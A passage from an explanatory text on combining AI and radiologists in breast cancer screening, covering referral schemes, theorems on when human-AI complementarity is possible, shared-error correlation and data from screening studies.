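The scheme gained 12 of the possible 70 cancers. It missed the other 58 because it left 10 cancers to the AI that only the radiologists would have found, and referred 48 to the radiologists that only the AI had found. When the radiologists got worse on the referred exams, the oracle still found 940 cancers. The AI now found more than the radiologists, with 850, so the possible gain rose from 70 to 90 even though the scheme now found fewer than the AI alone. A large possible gain is therefore weak evidence that a particular scheme will work.

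Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024) note in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* that researchers have rarely observed complementarity. They distinguish the theoretical potential for complementarity from the effect a team actually achieves, and trace the potential to two sources: one side has information the other lacks, or one side can do more with the same information.

### When no rule can help

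A real rule can only distinguish broad kinds of cases, whereas an oracle judges each case individually. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, model this by dividing the cases into "regimes". The human and the algorithm each have their own average loss within a regime. The combined system gives the human a weight between 0 and 1 in each regime. Referral is the special case in which every weight is 0 or 1.

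They make two assumptions. The combined loss in a regime depends only on the two separate losses there, and it always lies between them. Under these assumptions they prove that complementarity is impossible in each of the following situations:

- The human's loss is the same in every regime, and so is the algorithm's.
- One side is at least as good as the other in every regime.
- The human's weight is the same in every regime.
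- The combined loss is a convex function of the two losses, as it would be if the system always ended up with the worse of the two answers.

With a constant weight, the overall loss is a weighted average of the AI's and the human's losses, so it can't be lower than both. For example, referring 400 of the 1,000 cancers at random would find about 858, between the AI's 850 and the radiologists' 870. The second situation occurred in the changed example, where the AI was two percentage points better than the radiologists in both groups, and the scheme found 842 cancers, exactly what random referral would have achieved.

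Donahue and colleagues illustrate the possible outcomes with doctors and an algorithm grading the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. The loss is the average number of grades by which they are wrong. There are two equally common kinds of patient. In every row below, the doctors' average loss is 0.75 and the algorithm's is 0.50. Each cell gives the loss for the first kind of patient, then the second.

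| | Doctors' loss | Algorithm's loss | Weight on doctors | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the wrong side | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Mostly trusts the right side | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Same weights, losses vary more | 1.15, 0.35 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Same weights, both worse on the first kind | 1.48, 0.02 | 0.53, 0.47 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.45 |

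Only the last two rows achieve complementarity. The second row fails because a quarter of the weight stays on the wrong side. A strict referral rule that sent each kind of patient entirely to the better side would succeed, with a loss of (0.35 + 0.50)/2 = 0.425. The last row shows that complementarity is possible even when the doctors and the algorithm both find the same kind of patient harder, as they would with blurred images, provided the difference between their losses still varies enough.

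Their general condition makes this precise. Let *w* be the weight on the human, let *a* and *h* now stand for the two losses in a regime, and let *A* and *H* be the average losses. When the algorithm is better on average, complementarity requires

(*H* − *A*) · E[*w*] < Cov(*w*, *a* − *h*)

E is the average over all cases. Cov, the covariance, measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, here the weight on the human and the human's advantage. The left side is the loss from using the weaker decision-maker at all, and the right side is the gain from using it on the right cases. In the example of 1,000 cancers, the AI is the weaker one. If it decided a random 60% of the exams, the system would find 12 fewer cancers than the radiologists (60% of the 20-cancer gap). Choosing the exams by confidence adds 24, for a net gain of 12 over the radiologists.

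Donahue and colleagues also show that when the combined system beats both the human and the algorithm, not every group can gain compared with the human alone. If the loss fell in every regime, the algorithm would have to be better than the human in every regime, and complementarity would then be impossible. They also write that at least one group does worse than before, but their proof shows only that not every group gains. Under strict referral, the women whose exams go to radiologists get the same decisions as before, and all of the gain goes to the others.

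In referral, either the AI or the human gives each answer, so it is reasonable to assume that the combined loss lies between their separate losses. This assumption can fail when a doctor sees the AI's answer, because advice can change how people read a case, and the doctor may then notice something that both had missed.

### Why good probabilities are not enough

Donahue's conditions require knowing how well the human and the AI each do on each kind of case. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, asked whether a combined system could work with less information. They suppose that two or more agents give perfectly calibrated probabilities for a yes-or-no question and that a fixed rule turns these probabilities into a decision. They require only that the rule be at least as accurate as the least accurate agent on any set of cases. They prove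 that any such rule must always follow the same agent, except when another agent is completely certain or the favoured agent's probability is exactly one half.

The proof shows how to construct a set of cases that defeats any other rule. Consider the natural rule of following whichever side is more confident. Filling in their construction with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.8 gives this batch of 82 exams:

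| Exams | Cancer? | AI's probability | Radiologist's probability | More confident side's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | yes | 0.1 | 0.8 | clear |
| 4 | yes | 0.8 | 0.1 | clear |
| 36 | no | 0.1 | 0 | clear |
| 36 | no | 0 | 0.1 | clear |
| 1 | no | 0 | 0.8 | clear |
| 1 | no | 0.8 | 0 | clear |

The AI and the human are both perfectly calibrated. The AI gives a cancer probability of 0.1 to 40 exams, 4 of which show cancer, and 0.8 to 5 exams, 4 of which show cancer. The AI and the human each find 4 of the 8 cancers alone and raise one false alarm. Following whichever is more confident misses all 8 cancers, because 90% confidence that an exam is normal always overrides 80% confidence that it shows cancer.

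The AI's 0.1 is correct on average over its 40 exams, but the radiologist gives four of those exams 0.8, and all four show cancer. Calibration doesn't reveal this because it describes the AI and the radiologist separately. A rule that uses the 0.8 over the 0.1 would be perfect on this batch, but the same construction gives another batch, with the same pair of probabilities, on which that rule does worse than one of the two alone and no better than the other.

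A referral scheme with fixed cut-offs is a rule of this type, so the theorem applies to it. The example of faint lesions and surgical scars in the discussion of Chow's rule is a milder case, in which referral made more errors than either the AI or the human alone. The theorem shows that calibration alone can't guarantee against such failures, but it doesn't imply that they are common.

Peng and colleagues describe three ways around the result. One side can decide every case except those where the other is certain, which amounts to letting the other side correct obvious mistakes. The agents can also be independent, as in Condorcet's jury theorem, where a majority vote among independent voters who are each right more than half the time is right more often than any one of them. But nobody can ensure that a radiologist and an AI are independent. The remaining way is to learn from past cases where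 both sides' answers and the truth are known, as learning to defer does. The two conditions above also require records of such cases.

The theorem has gaps that matter for screening. It counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad, and Peng and colleagues leave open whether complementarity can be guaranteed without extra conditions under other losses. They note that under squared error, averaging the probabilities never does worse than the worst agent. They also leave open the case of questions with more than two possible answers. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) works outside the theorem's setting by having the human and the AI together produce a list of possible answers, and these joint lists outperformed those of either alone.

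Past records lose some of their value whenever a supplier updates the AI. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a person who blends their own estimate with that of an AI whose quality is uncertain. If the person knew exactly how both estimates relate to the truth, any new information in the AI's estimate would help. Without that knowledge, and with normally distributed errors, some blend is guaranteed to do better than the human alone if and only if

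γ < δ · (share of the variation in the human's estimates that is noise)

Here δ is the lowest covariance with the truth that the person thinks the AI could have, and γ is the highest covariance between the human's errors and the AI's. If δ is 0.2 and half of the human's variation is noise, γ must be below 0.1 to guarantee a gain over the human. If the errors never tend to go in the same direction, γ is zero or negative and even a weak AI is sure to help. Byun and Wilder found that the errors of people and language models did tend to go in the same direction on real forecasting questions. Their guarantee covers only the comparison with the human, so the blend could still be worse than the AI alone.

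### Seven clinical datasets

The paper by Campagner and colleagues that defined synergy also gives conditions for it. They study people who see both judgements and combine them, which they distinguish from referral, but the conditions have the same form for referral. "Human Correction" means that when the final decision follows the human against the AI, the human is right more often than wrong. "Algorithmic Correction" is the same with the roles reversed. If the final decision always keeps an answer that the human and the AI agree on, complementarity holds exactly when both kinds of correction hold. In a referral scheme, the final decision follows the human on the referred cases, so in the example of 1,000 cancers, Human Correction becomes 80 > 48 and Algorithmic Correction becomes 22 > 10.

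People who see both answers sometimes reject an answer that they and the AI agreed on. Campagner and colleagues therefore add a more general condition, which requires each margin of correction to exceed the net harm from these reversals. The net harm is the right answers overturned minus the wrong answers fixed.

They tested the conditions on seven clinical datasets in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The oracle column is calculated from their counts.

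| | Doctors first | AI | Final decision | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76.3% | 80.2% | 77.3% | 94.6% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59.3% | 70.0% | 66.4% | 79.9% |
| Spinal X-rays | 78.8% | 77.8% | 88.2% | 95.1% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73.0% | 83.5% | 77.9% | 92.9% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 77.7% | 80.8% | 80.3% | 89.7% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 82.6% | 80.0% | 84.2% | 94.6% |
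| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 76.9% | 72.9% | 80.2% | 87.0% |

The final decisions beat both the AI alone and the doctors alone in three datasets: spinal X-rays, ulcerative colitis and colorectal lesions. The other datasets also had plenty of room for improvement. On the knee scans, the oracle would have been right 14 percentage points more often than the AI, but the doctors' final decisions were 3 points worse than the AI's.

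In all four failures, the AI had been more accurate than the doctors and Human Correction failed. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI can suppress the human corrections that the combination needs. Part of this pattern follows mathematically. They prove that when the AI is more accurate and nobody changes an answer on which the human and the AI agree, Human Correction fails exactly when complementarity does.

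Their counts also fit better with doctors overruling the AI too often than with doctors failing to correct it. In the four failures, doctors who had been right when the AI was wrong kept their answer 85% to 91% of the time, but doctors who had been wrong when the AI was right accepted its answer only 16% to 41% of the time. Doctors accepted the AI's corrections at the same rate in the ulcerative colitis data as in the inflammation data (34%), but they succeeded in the ulcerative colitis data because they had been more accurate than the AI from the start. Rejecting corrections does more harm when the AI is more accurate than the doctors. A referral rule avoids this problem on the automated cases, where nobody can overrule the AI.

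The successes don't fully carry over to referral either. In the ulcerative colitis data, doctors gave 70 more right answers in their final decisions than in their first judgements. More than half of that gain came from cases where the doctor and the AI had agreed. In those cases, doctors changed 15 right answers to wrong ones but corrected 52 shared errors, which referral can't do. Five of the seven datasets also used a simulated AI, and the spinal study, which had the largest gain, involved only 7 orthopaedists and 12 images.

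*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) provides a theoretical counterpart to the dominance trap. In its model, the combined system beats both the human and the AI only if the AI is good enough to help a person who uses it imperfectly, but not so good that it would do better alone. This range of AI ability narrows as the human's information overlaps more with the AI's, and when the overlap is small, even a weak AI helps.

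### Testing whether experts know something the AI doesn't

Before building a referral scheme, a hospital might want to know whether its doctors have any information that the AI lacks. Comparing the doctors' accuracy with the AI's doesn't settle this, because a doctor may notice an important fact about a patient that the AI lacks and still make more errors, for instance by weighing the other evidence badly.

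Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a test called ExpertTest:

1. Pair up past patients whose data look identical, or nearly identical, to the algorithm.
2. Swap the doctors' decisions within each pair at random, and count the errors that result.
3. Repeat this many times, and find how often the swapped decisions do as well as the real ones.

If the doctors use only the algorithm's data, swapping their decisions between two patients with identical data shouldn't matter. If swapping nearly always adds errors, the doctors must be distinguishing between patients whom the algorithm can't tell apart.

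The team applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for nine patient characteristics, such as blood pressure and pulse. About 42% of the patients needed hospital care. The doctors admitted 86% of all patients, including 99% of those who needed care, but only 55% of their decisions were correct. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have included 98% of those who needed care and been correct for 60% of patients, so the score was arguably more accurate than the doctors.

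The doctors still used information that the score lacked. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine characteristics, swapping the doctors' decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed errors in 2. Without extra information, those 44 pairs should have split about evenly, and a result this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. The extra information may have included whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and are not part of the score.

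A positive result means that the doctors' decisions could improve any algorithm trained on those nine characteristics. It doesn't show by how much, and in the other 956 pairs a swap made no difference. Alur and colleagues call it a necessary condition for complementarity, because someone still has to find a way to use the information. In the 1,000-cancer example, doctors can know something extra and still be worse than the AI on every group of cases that a rule can identify. The test also assumes that the doctor's decision doesn't affect the outcome.

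Mammograms are a harder case because no two images are identical, and the team says the test doesn't scale naturally to data with so many dimensions. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) get around this by grouping cases so that no algorithm in a whole class can predict the outcome within a group much better than chance. If the experts' answers still correlate with the outcome within such a group, a simple formula based on those answers predicts it better than every algorithm in the class. The formula reduces squared error by at least four times the squared covariance between answer and outcome, minus a small allowance for imperfect grouping. A covariance of 0.1, for example, gives a reduction of at least 0.04 before that allowance.

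In an X-ray task, people were no better than the algorithms on average, but their judgement could improve predictions for a group of nearly 30% of the patients. The method can identify such patients in advance. Human judgement also helped a good deal on cases where several models agreed. A rule that refers a case only when models disagree would leave those cases to the AI.

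## How do shared errors limit the gain?

In the example of 1,000 cancers, the AI missed 150 and the radiologists missed 130. Both missed the same 60, so together they could detect at most 940. The number of shared errors depends on the two miss rates and on the error correlation, φ, which measures how strongly the two sets of misses tend to fall on the same women.

### Calculating φ

Let e_A be the share of cancers the AI misses, e_H the share the radiologists miss, and *m* the share both miss. If the misses had nothing to do with each other, the radiologists would miss 13% of the AI's 150 missed cancers, just as they miss 13% of all cancers. That would make 19.5 shared errors, or *m* = e_A · e_H. The correlation compares the actual *m* with this figure:

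φ = (*m* − e_A · e_H) / √( e_A(1 − e_A) · e_H(1 − e_H) )

Solving for *m* gives the share that both miss:

*m* = e_A · e_H + φ · √( e_A(1 − e_A) · e_H(1 − e_H) )

In the example, the square root is 0.12, so φ is (0.06 − 0.0195)/0.12, or about 0.34. If the miss rates stay the same, every increase of 0.1 in φ adds 12 shared errors per 1,000 cancers and lowers the ceiling by 12. In the table below, the AI always finds 850 cancers and the radiologists 870, and only the overlap changes.

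| | Both miss | φ | Ceiling | Largest possible gain over the radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated misses | 19.5 | 0 | 980.5 | 110.5 |
| Original example | 60 | 0.34 | 940 | 70 |
| Heavy overlap | 110 | 0.75 | 890 | 20 |

A study that reports only the separate accuracies of the AI and the human reviewers can't show which row applies. The original scheme achieved a gain of 12 out of a possible 70, or about a sixth. With heavy overlap, the same share of the possible gain would be 3 or 4 cancers per 1,000.

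When the two miss rates differ, φ can't reach 1. The radiologists miss only 130 cancers here, so at most 130 misses can be shared, which caps φ at 0.92. With no shared errors, φ would be −0.16.

The correlation can also rise without changing the ceiling. Suppose a new version of the AI finds 50 of the 90 cancers that only the radiologists had found, and nothing else changes. The AI now finds 900, and φ rises from 0.34 to 0.47, but both sides still miss the same 60 cancers, so the ceiling is still 940. The possible gain over the better side falls from 70 to 40, because the AI is now the better side. The number of shared errors is therefore more useful for planning a scheme than φ, which mainly measures how far that number is from what would be expected if the misses were unrelated.

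A programme should do this calculation separately for women with cancer and healthy women, as with the two conditions for complementarity. In the invented batch of 10,000 exams, φ is 0.24 over all women, but 60 of the 70 shared errors are false alarms, so that figure is of little use for judging missed cancers.

### Why separate readers miss the same cancers

Two readers who never confer can still miss the same cancers, because some cancers are harder to see than others. Suppose that 80% of cancers are easier to see and 20% are harder, and that each reader misses 5% of the easier ones and half of the harder ones. Suppose also that the readers' misses are independent within each group. Each reader then misses 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14% of all cancers. Both readers miss 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.5² = 5.2%, compared with 0.14² = 1.96% if their misses were independent across all cancers.

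The gap arises because the cancers one reader misses are more likely to be hard ones. Of the 140 cancers per 1,000 that one reader misses, 100 come from the hard group. The other reader misses 37% of those 140, compared with 14% of all cancers.

This way of thinking about shared errors comes from research on software. For systems in which a failure could be fatal, such as flight control, engineers sometimes have separate teams write the same program and let the programs vote on each output. It was tempting to assume that the programs would fail independently, as engineers often assume for hardware components. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, instead gave each input a difficulty, the share of programmers whose program would fail on it. For two programs written separately,

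P(both fail) = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. For the cancers, it is 0.8 × 0.09² + 0.2 × 0.36² = 0.0324, which equals the difference between 5.2% and 1.96%. Dividing the variance by 0.14 × 0.86 gives a φ of 0.27.

A variance can't be negative, so on average such programs fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee prove that the two rates are equal only if all inputs that can occur are equally difficult.

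Errors can be rare and still be largely shared. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would fail over 100,000 times less often than a single program. When some inputs are harder than others, the vote fails only about 100 times less often, though Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varied and had to assume it. Voting increases the failure rate on inputs that most programs get wrong. If 60% of programs fail on an input, a majority vote among three fails about 65% of the time. A panel of radiologists deciding by majority vote would likewise miss cancers that most radiologists overlook more often than a single radiologist would.

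*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews the evidence from experiments. In the best-known one, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million test cases. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Groups of three versions that decided by majority vote were still about ten times as reliable as single versions on average, although some groups did worse than some single versions. Shared errors made the gain smaller than independence predicts but didn't remove it.

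#### When different cases are hard

An AI and a radiologist work in more different ways than two radiologists do, so they may find different cancers hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs written by different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty for every input. The variance is replaced by a covariance:

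P(both fail) = average difficulty for A × average difficulty for B + covariance

The covariance is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, which makes joint failures rarer than they would be under independence. This advantage may not last. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each software version more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse.

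Both models describe averages over all possible pairings of an AI with a group of radiologists. A particular pair may share more or fewer errors than average, so the overlap in their errors has to be measured.

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, brought this approach to mammography. They studied a computer-aided detection tool, which marks suspicious spots for a radiologist to examine and decides nothing itself. They give an example with invented numbers of a realistic size:

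| | Tool misses | Reader misses when the tool is right | Reader misses when the tool is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cancers | 7% | 14% | 18% |
| Difficult cancers | 41% | 40% | 90% |

If 10% of cancers are difficult, the reader misses 18.9% of all cancers. Cutting the tool's misses on easy cancers by 90% lowers that rate only to 18.7%, because the reader does almost as well on those cancers without the tool's help. The same cut on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%, even though they are much rarer.

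Theoretical work on human-AI teams often makes the simpler assumption that the human and the AI judge independently given the true diagnosis, which means a φ of 0 among women with cancer. Campagner and colleagues, for example, include this condition in their baseline but acknowledge that it may not hold in many real deployments.

Clinicians can also assume independence without noticing it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* models "correlation neglect", in which people treat an AI's advice as independent of what they already know and so count shared evidence twice. In the example with easy and hard cancers, two normal readings leave 5.2% of cancers undetected. Someone who assumed independence would expect 1.96%, underestimating the remaining risk by a factor of about 2.7. Better AI doesn't necessarily solve this. In the paper's model, if the AI improves but keeps drawing on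 the same pool of sources, the human already has roughly the same share of its information as before.

### Cleared exams and referred exams

Shared errors have opposite effects on how a scheme looks, depending on whether the AI clears the exams or refers them.

Suppose the AI clears a group of exams that contains 40 cancers. If the radiologists' misses were unrelated to the AI's, they would have found about 35 of these, so clearing the exams means missing 35 cancers that ordinary reading would have found. If the radiologists would have missed 30 of the 40, that number falls to 10. If they would have missed all 40, it falls to zero, and the filter looks perfectly safe. In all three cases, 40 women with cancer receive a normal result. A high φ therefore makes it easier to show that automation does no extra harm, but it also limits how many of the cancers that radiologists miss the scheme can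 find.

The scheme relies on radiologists being accurate on the exams the AI refers, and they are less accurate when those exams are hard for them too. Suppose that, of 1,000 cancers, 200 are hard for the AI and 200, not necessarily the same ones, are hard for the radiologists. Each misses half of its hard cancers and 5% of the other 800, so each finds 860 alone. If the AI refers exactly the 200 that are hard for it, the number found in total depends on how many of those are also hard for the radiologists.

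| Hard cancers | Both miss | φ | Ceiling | Radiologists miss, of 200 referred | Scheme finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same for both | 52 | 0.27 | 948 | 100 | 860 |
| Unrelated | 19.6 | 0 | 980.4 | 28 | 932 |
| None in common | 11.5 | −0.07 | 988.5 | 10 | 950 |

Referral doesn't help if the AI and the radiologists find the same cancers hard to detect. In that case, the radiologists miss 100 of the referred cancers, as many as the AI would have missed.

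Yet the ceiling in that row is still 88 cancers above what either the AI or the radiologists find alone. The AI and the radiologists often miss different cancers within the hard group, but the AI's uncertainty doesn't indicate which will be right on a given exam. Moving from the bottom row to the top lowers the ceiling by about 40 cancers and the number the scheme finds by 90, so shared difficulty can reduce what a real referral rule finds by much more than it lowers the ceiling.

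Strigini and colleagues distinguish two benefits of adding a second reader or a machine. Redundancy gives a second chance to catch a random slip, while diversity helps when the two sides have different systematic weaknesses. Decision referral relies on diversity, because only one side's answer counts for each exam. A scheme could add redundancy by having both sides judge the 200 referred cancers and recalling the woman if either flags her exam. If both sides found the same cancers hard, this would miss 50 of the 200 instead of 100 and raise the total detected from 860 to 910. It would also combine the false alarms of both sides. The safety net described earlier does something similar for exams that a radiologist has judged normal.

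### How much correlation a combined answer can tolerate

A system can also merge the two answers instead of choosing one. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) derive when correlation harms such a combination. In their model, the human and the machine each have a hidden, noisy score for every possible answer. Ability, *a*, is how far the right answer's score tends to exceed the others, and ρ is the correlation between the human's scores and the machine's.

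This ρ differs from φ because it compares levels of confidence instead of counting errors. For example, if two readers each miss 14% of cancers and their scores follow a normal distribution, a ρ of 0.4 corresponds to a φ of only about 0.2.

If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 on both sides, the accuracy of the merged answer increases with

r² = (a_H² + a_M² − 2ρ · a_H · a_M) / (1 − ρ²)

where H stands for the human and M for the machine. Steyvers and colleagues show that more correlation lowers accuracy if and only if ρ is below the ratio of the smaller ability to the larger. With abilities of 1 and 0.8, this limit is 0.8:

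| ρ | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r² | 1.64 | 1.19 | 1.00 | 1.05 |

The stronger partner alone would have an r² of 1, so at a ρ of 0.8 the weaker one adds nothing. Above 0.8, the two scores share so much noise that the weaker one can help cancel the noise in the stronger one. A referral rule can't benefit from this, because it only picks one of the two answers.

The limit describes when extra correlation hurts, not when a combination beats both sides. Steyvers and colleagues also define complementarity as a human-machine pair beating both a pair of humans and a pair of machines, whereas the test used so far compares the combination with one human and one machine. Their definition suits a clinic that could hire a second radiologist instead of buying an AI.

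In a test of the model, 145 people and five image-recognition networks sorted 4,800 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as chair, boat and bear. The estimated correlation, ρ, was around 0.4 between a human and a machine, compared with about 0.7 between two humans and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines. A machine could therefore help a person more than a second person would, even if the machine was less accurate than the second person.

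This advantage holds only within a limited range of abilities. To predict results across their experiments, Steyvers and colleagues used correlations (ρ) of 0.33 for human-machine pairs, 0.62 for human pairs and 0.71 for machine pairs. With these values, their formulas predict that the mixed pair wins only if the machine's ability is between 0.79 and 1.39 times the human's. If human and machine were uncorrelated, the range would widen to between 0.48 and 2.43. Even then, a very weak machine would add less than a second person, and a very strong one would gain more from a second machine.

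These correlations apply to everyday objects in distorted photographs, so they don't show how much the errors of radiologists and a cancer-detection AI overlap. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the same model to combine people with language models, and estimates the correlation from data instead of assuming it.

### Estimating the overlap from paired readings

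A screening programme can build the joint outcome table from exams that the AI and the radiologists have judged separately:

1. Run the AI on past exams that radiologists read without seeing its output.
2. Follow the women long enough to identify interval cancers as well as screen-detected ones.
3. Among the women with cancer, count how many both sides found, only the AI found, only the radiologists found, and neither found.
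4. Repeat the count separately for the exams that the scheme would automate and those it would refer.

The last step is needed because the overall φ doesn't show whether the radiologists do better than the AI on the referred exams.

The radiologist's and the AI's readings must be separate because seeing the AI's advice can itself lead to shared errors. If radiologists who see the AI's output tend to miss the cancers it misses, they may be relying on it, or those cancers may be hard for everyone to detect. Strigini and colleagues warn that ordinary trial data may not be enough to distinguish these explanations. It helps to have readings of the same exams with and without the AI's output. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed a study in which 50 professionals interpreted 180 mammograms with and without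 computer support.

Researchers can also estimate difficulty directly from studies with many readers. If 30 of 50 unaided readers miss a cancer, its difficulty is about 0.6, and researchers can check whether the AI tends to miss the more difficult cancers. Littlewood and colleagues thought such estimates were unlikely to be feasible for a new software project, because they would require many separately written versions of the same program.

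#### Missing cancers in the records

The cancers that both sides miss are also the most likely to be absent from the data. Suppose a study of the 1,000 cancers includes only those that the AI or the radiologists found. It leaves out the 60 shared errors and counts 940 cancers, of which the radiologists missed 70 and the AI missed 90. The calculated φ is then −0.09 instead of 0.34, so the two sides appear to complement each other better than independent readers would. Following the women for interval cancers reduces this bias but still misses cancers that take longer to appear.

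In the German data of Leibig and colleagues, double reading has no misses by construction, so the φ between its misses and the AI's is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

#### Few cancers, wide uncertainty

Cancers are rare in screening, and shared errors are rarer still, so measuring their rate takes many exams. At 8 cancers per 1,000 exams, a programme needs about 19,000 exams to collect 150 cancers. Even if the AI and the radiologists never missed the same cancer among those 150, the true rate of shared errors could still be about 2%, because a 2% rate would produce no shared errors in 150 cancers about 5% of the time (0.98¹⁵⁰ = 0.048). Two readers who each missed 14% of cancers independently would also share errors on roughly 2% of them.

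Littlewood and colleagues describe the same problem in safety-critical software. Testers must run about 4,600 demands in a row without a failure before they can be 99% confident that a system fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000.

Finding a few shared errors doesn't pin down the possible gain either. If the AI and the radiologists miss the same 9 of the 150 cancers, the estimated rate of shared errors is 6%, as in the original example, but the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 11%. If the AI misses 15% of cancers and the radiologists miss 13%, φ could then be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.75, and the largest possible gain over the radiologists could be anywhere from 100 to 20 more cancers detected per 1,000. The true uncertainty is larger because the two miss rates are also only rough estimates when based on 150 cancers. Narrowing the interval for shared errors to one percentage point on either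 side would take about 2,200 cancers, or roughly 270,000 screening exams.

Researchers can get more cancers from fewer exams by assembling a test set with extra cancers, but the tool's and the reader's misses may not overlap as much in that set as they do in practice, or may overlap more. In an example by Strigini and colleagues, 20% of the cancers in the trial are difficult, compared with 10% in the field. The φ between the tool's misses and the reader's is 0.35 in the trial and 0.24 in the field, even though the tool and the reader each perform equally well in both settings on any given kind of cancer. A team that knows how common each kind is in practice can correct for this by estimating miss rates and shared errors separately for each kind, then reweighting them. This leaves even fewer cancers for each estimate, and it assumes that radiologists read a test set with extra cancers as they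 would read ordinary screening exams.

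## Do AI systems and radiologists miss the same cancers?

AI systems and radiologists miss many of the same cancers, roughly twice as many as they would if their misses were unrelated. Each also finds some cancers that the other misses. Most of the evidence comes from researchers running an AI on old exams that radiologists had read without AI.

### How much the misses overlap

In the largest of these comparisons, *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues (2023) ran Lunit's software on 249,402 exams from southern Denmark and counted the cancers diagnosed within two years. They chose a cut-off at which the AI found about as many cancers as the first of the two radiologists who read each exam. Of the 2,033 cancers, the first reader found 1,291 and the AI found 1,292, but the two disagreed on 23% of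 them. From these figures we can calculate, to within a few cancers, how many both found, how many each found alone, and how many both missed.

Three smaller sets of records also give the full table. *Screening mammography performance according to breast density* covers 143 cancers from South Korean screening. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* covers 454 cancers in the other breast of women who had already had breast cancer. The third set is Norwegian and comes from *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review by Zeng, Houssami and colleagues (2024). The human results in the Norwegian row come from double reading, so every screen-detected cancer counts as found and every interval cancer as missed.

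| | Cancers | Both found | Only the AI | Only the radiologists | Neither | Neither, if misses were unrelated | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, first reader | 2,033 | 1,057 | 235 | 234 | 507 | 270 | 0.50 |
| South Korea, screening | 143 | 79 | 17 | 21 | 26 | 14 | 0.39 |
| South Korea, other breast | 454 | 205 | 66 | 38 | 145 | 85 | 0.54 |
| Norway, double reading | 957 | 653 | 92 | 99 | 113 | 45 | 0.41 |

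All four correlations are higher than the 0.34 in the example of 1,000 cancers, but an oracle would still find 8 to 12 more of every 100 cancers than the AI or the radiologists, whichever found more. The Norwegian row makes the AI look better than it should, because the AI's cut-off flagged about 10% of all exams, while double reading recalls about 3%. The South Korean screening row includes so few cancers that its φ could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.5.

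The possible gain shrinks when human review is stronger. In Denmark, an oracle choosing between the AI and the first reader would find about 75% of the cancers, but ordinary double reading, with a third radiologist settling disagreements, already found 74%. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* (Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues, 2023) tested another product, Transpara, on nearly the same exams. Double reading found 1,509 of the 2,041 cancers in that study. The AI flagged 139 interval cancers, and double reading had recalled at most 30 of the same women, so only the AI flagged between 109 and 139 cancers, or 5% to 7% of the total. To do so, it recalled 48% more women than the first reader did.

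Studies with many readers can show more directly whether AI and radiologists miss the same lesions. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, the AI failed to locate 13 malignant lesions, 4% of those in the test set. The median human error rate on these lesions was 62.6%, so most readers missed most of them too. The 13 included masses, calcifications (specks of calcium), asymmetric areas and a distortion, so no single type of lesion explains the overlap.

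### How the choice of cancers changes the result

Two of the six accuracy studies that Zeng and colleagues reviewed counted only screen-detected cancers. The Danish data show how much that choice matters. The AI and its cut-off are the same in every row of this table, which gives the share of cancers each side found:

| Cancers counted | First reader | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected only (1,475) | 84.9% | 79.1% |
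| Interval only (558) | 7.0% | 22.6% |
| Both (2,033) | 63.5% | 63.6% |
| Both, plus cancers diagnosed in the next round or up to seven years later | 31.5% | 35.9% |

As in the German data of Leibig and colleagues, the screen-detected group contains no cancers that double reading missed, so it can't be used to test whether the AI detects any that double reading misses. Looking only at this group also excludes most of the cancers that both the first reader and the AI missed, because at least 393 of the roughly 507 in the Danish data were interval cancers. Among the screen-detected cancers alone, φ falls from 0.50 to between 0.1 and 0.3.

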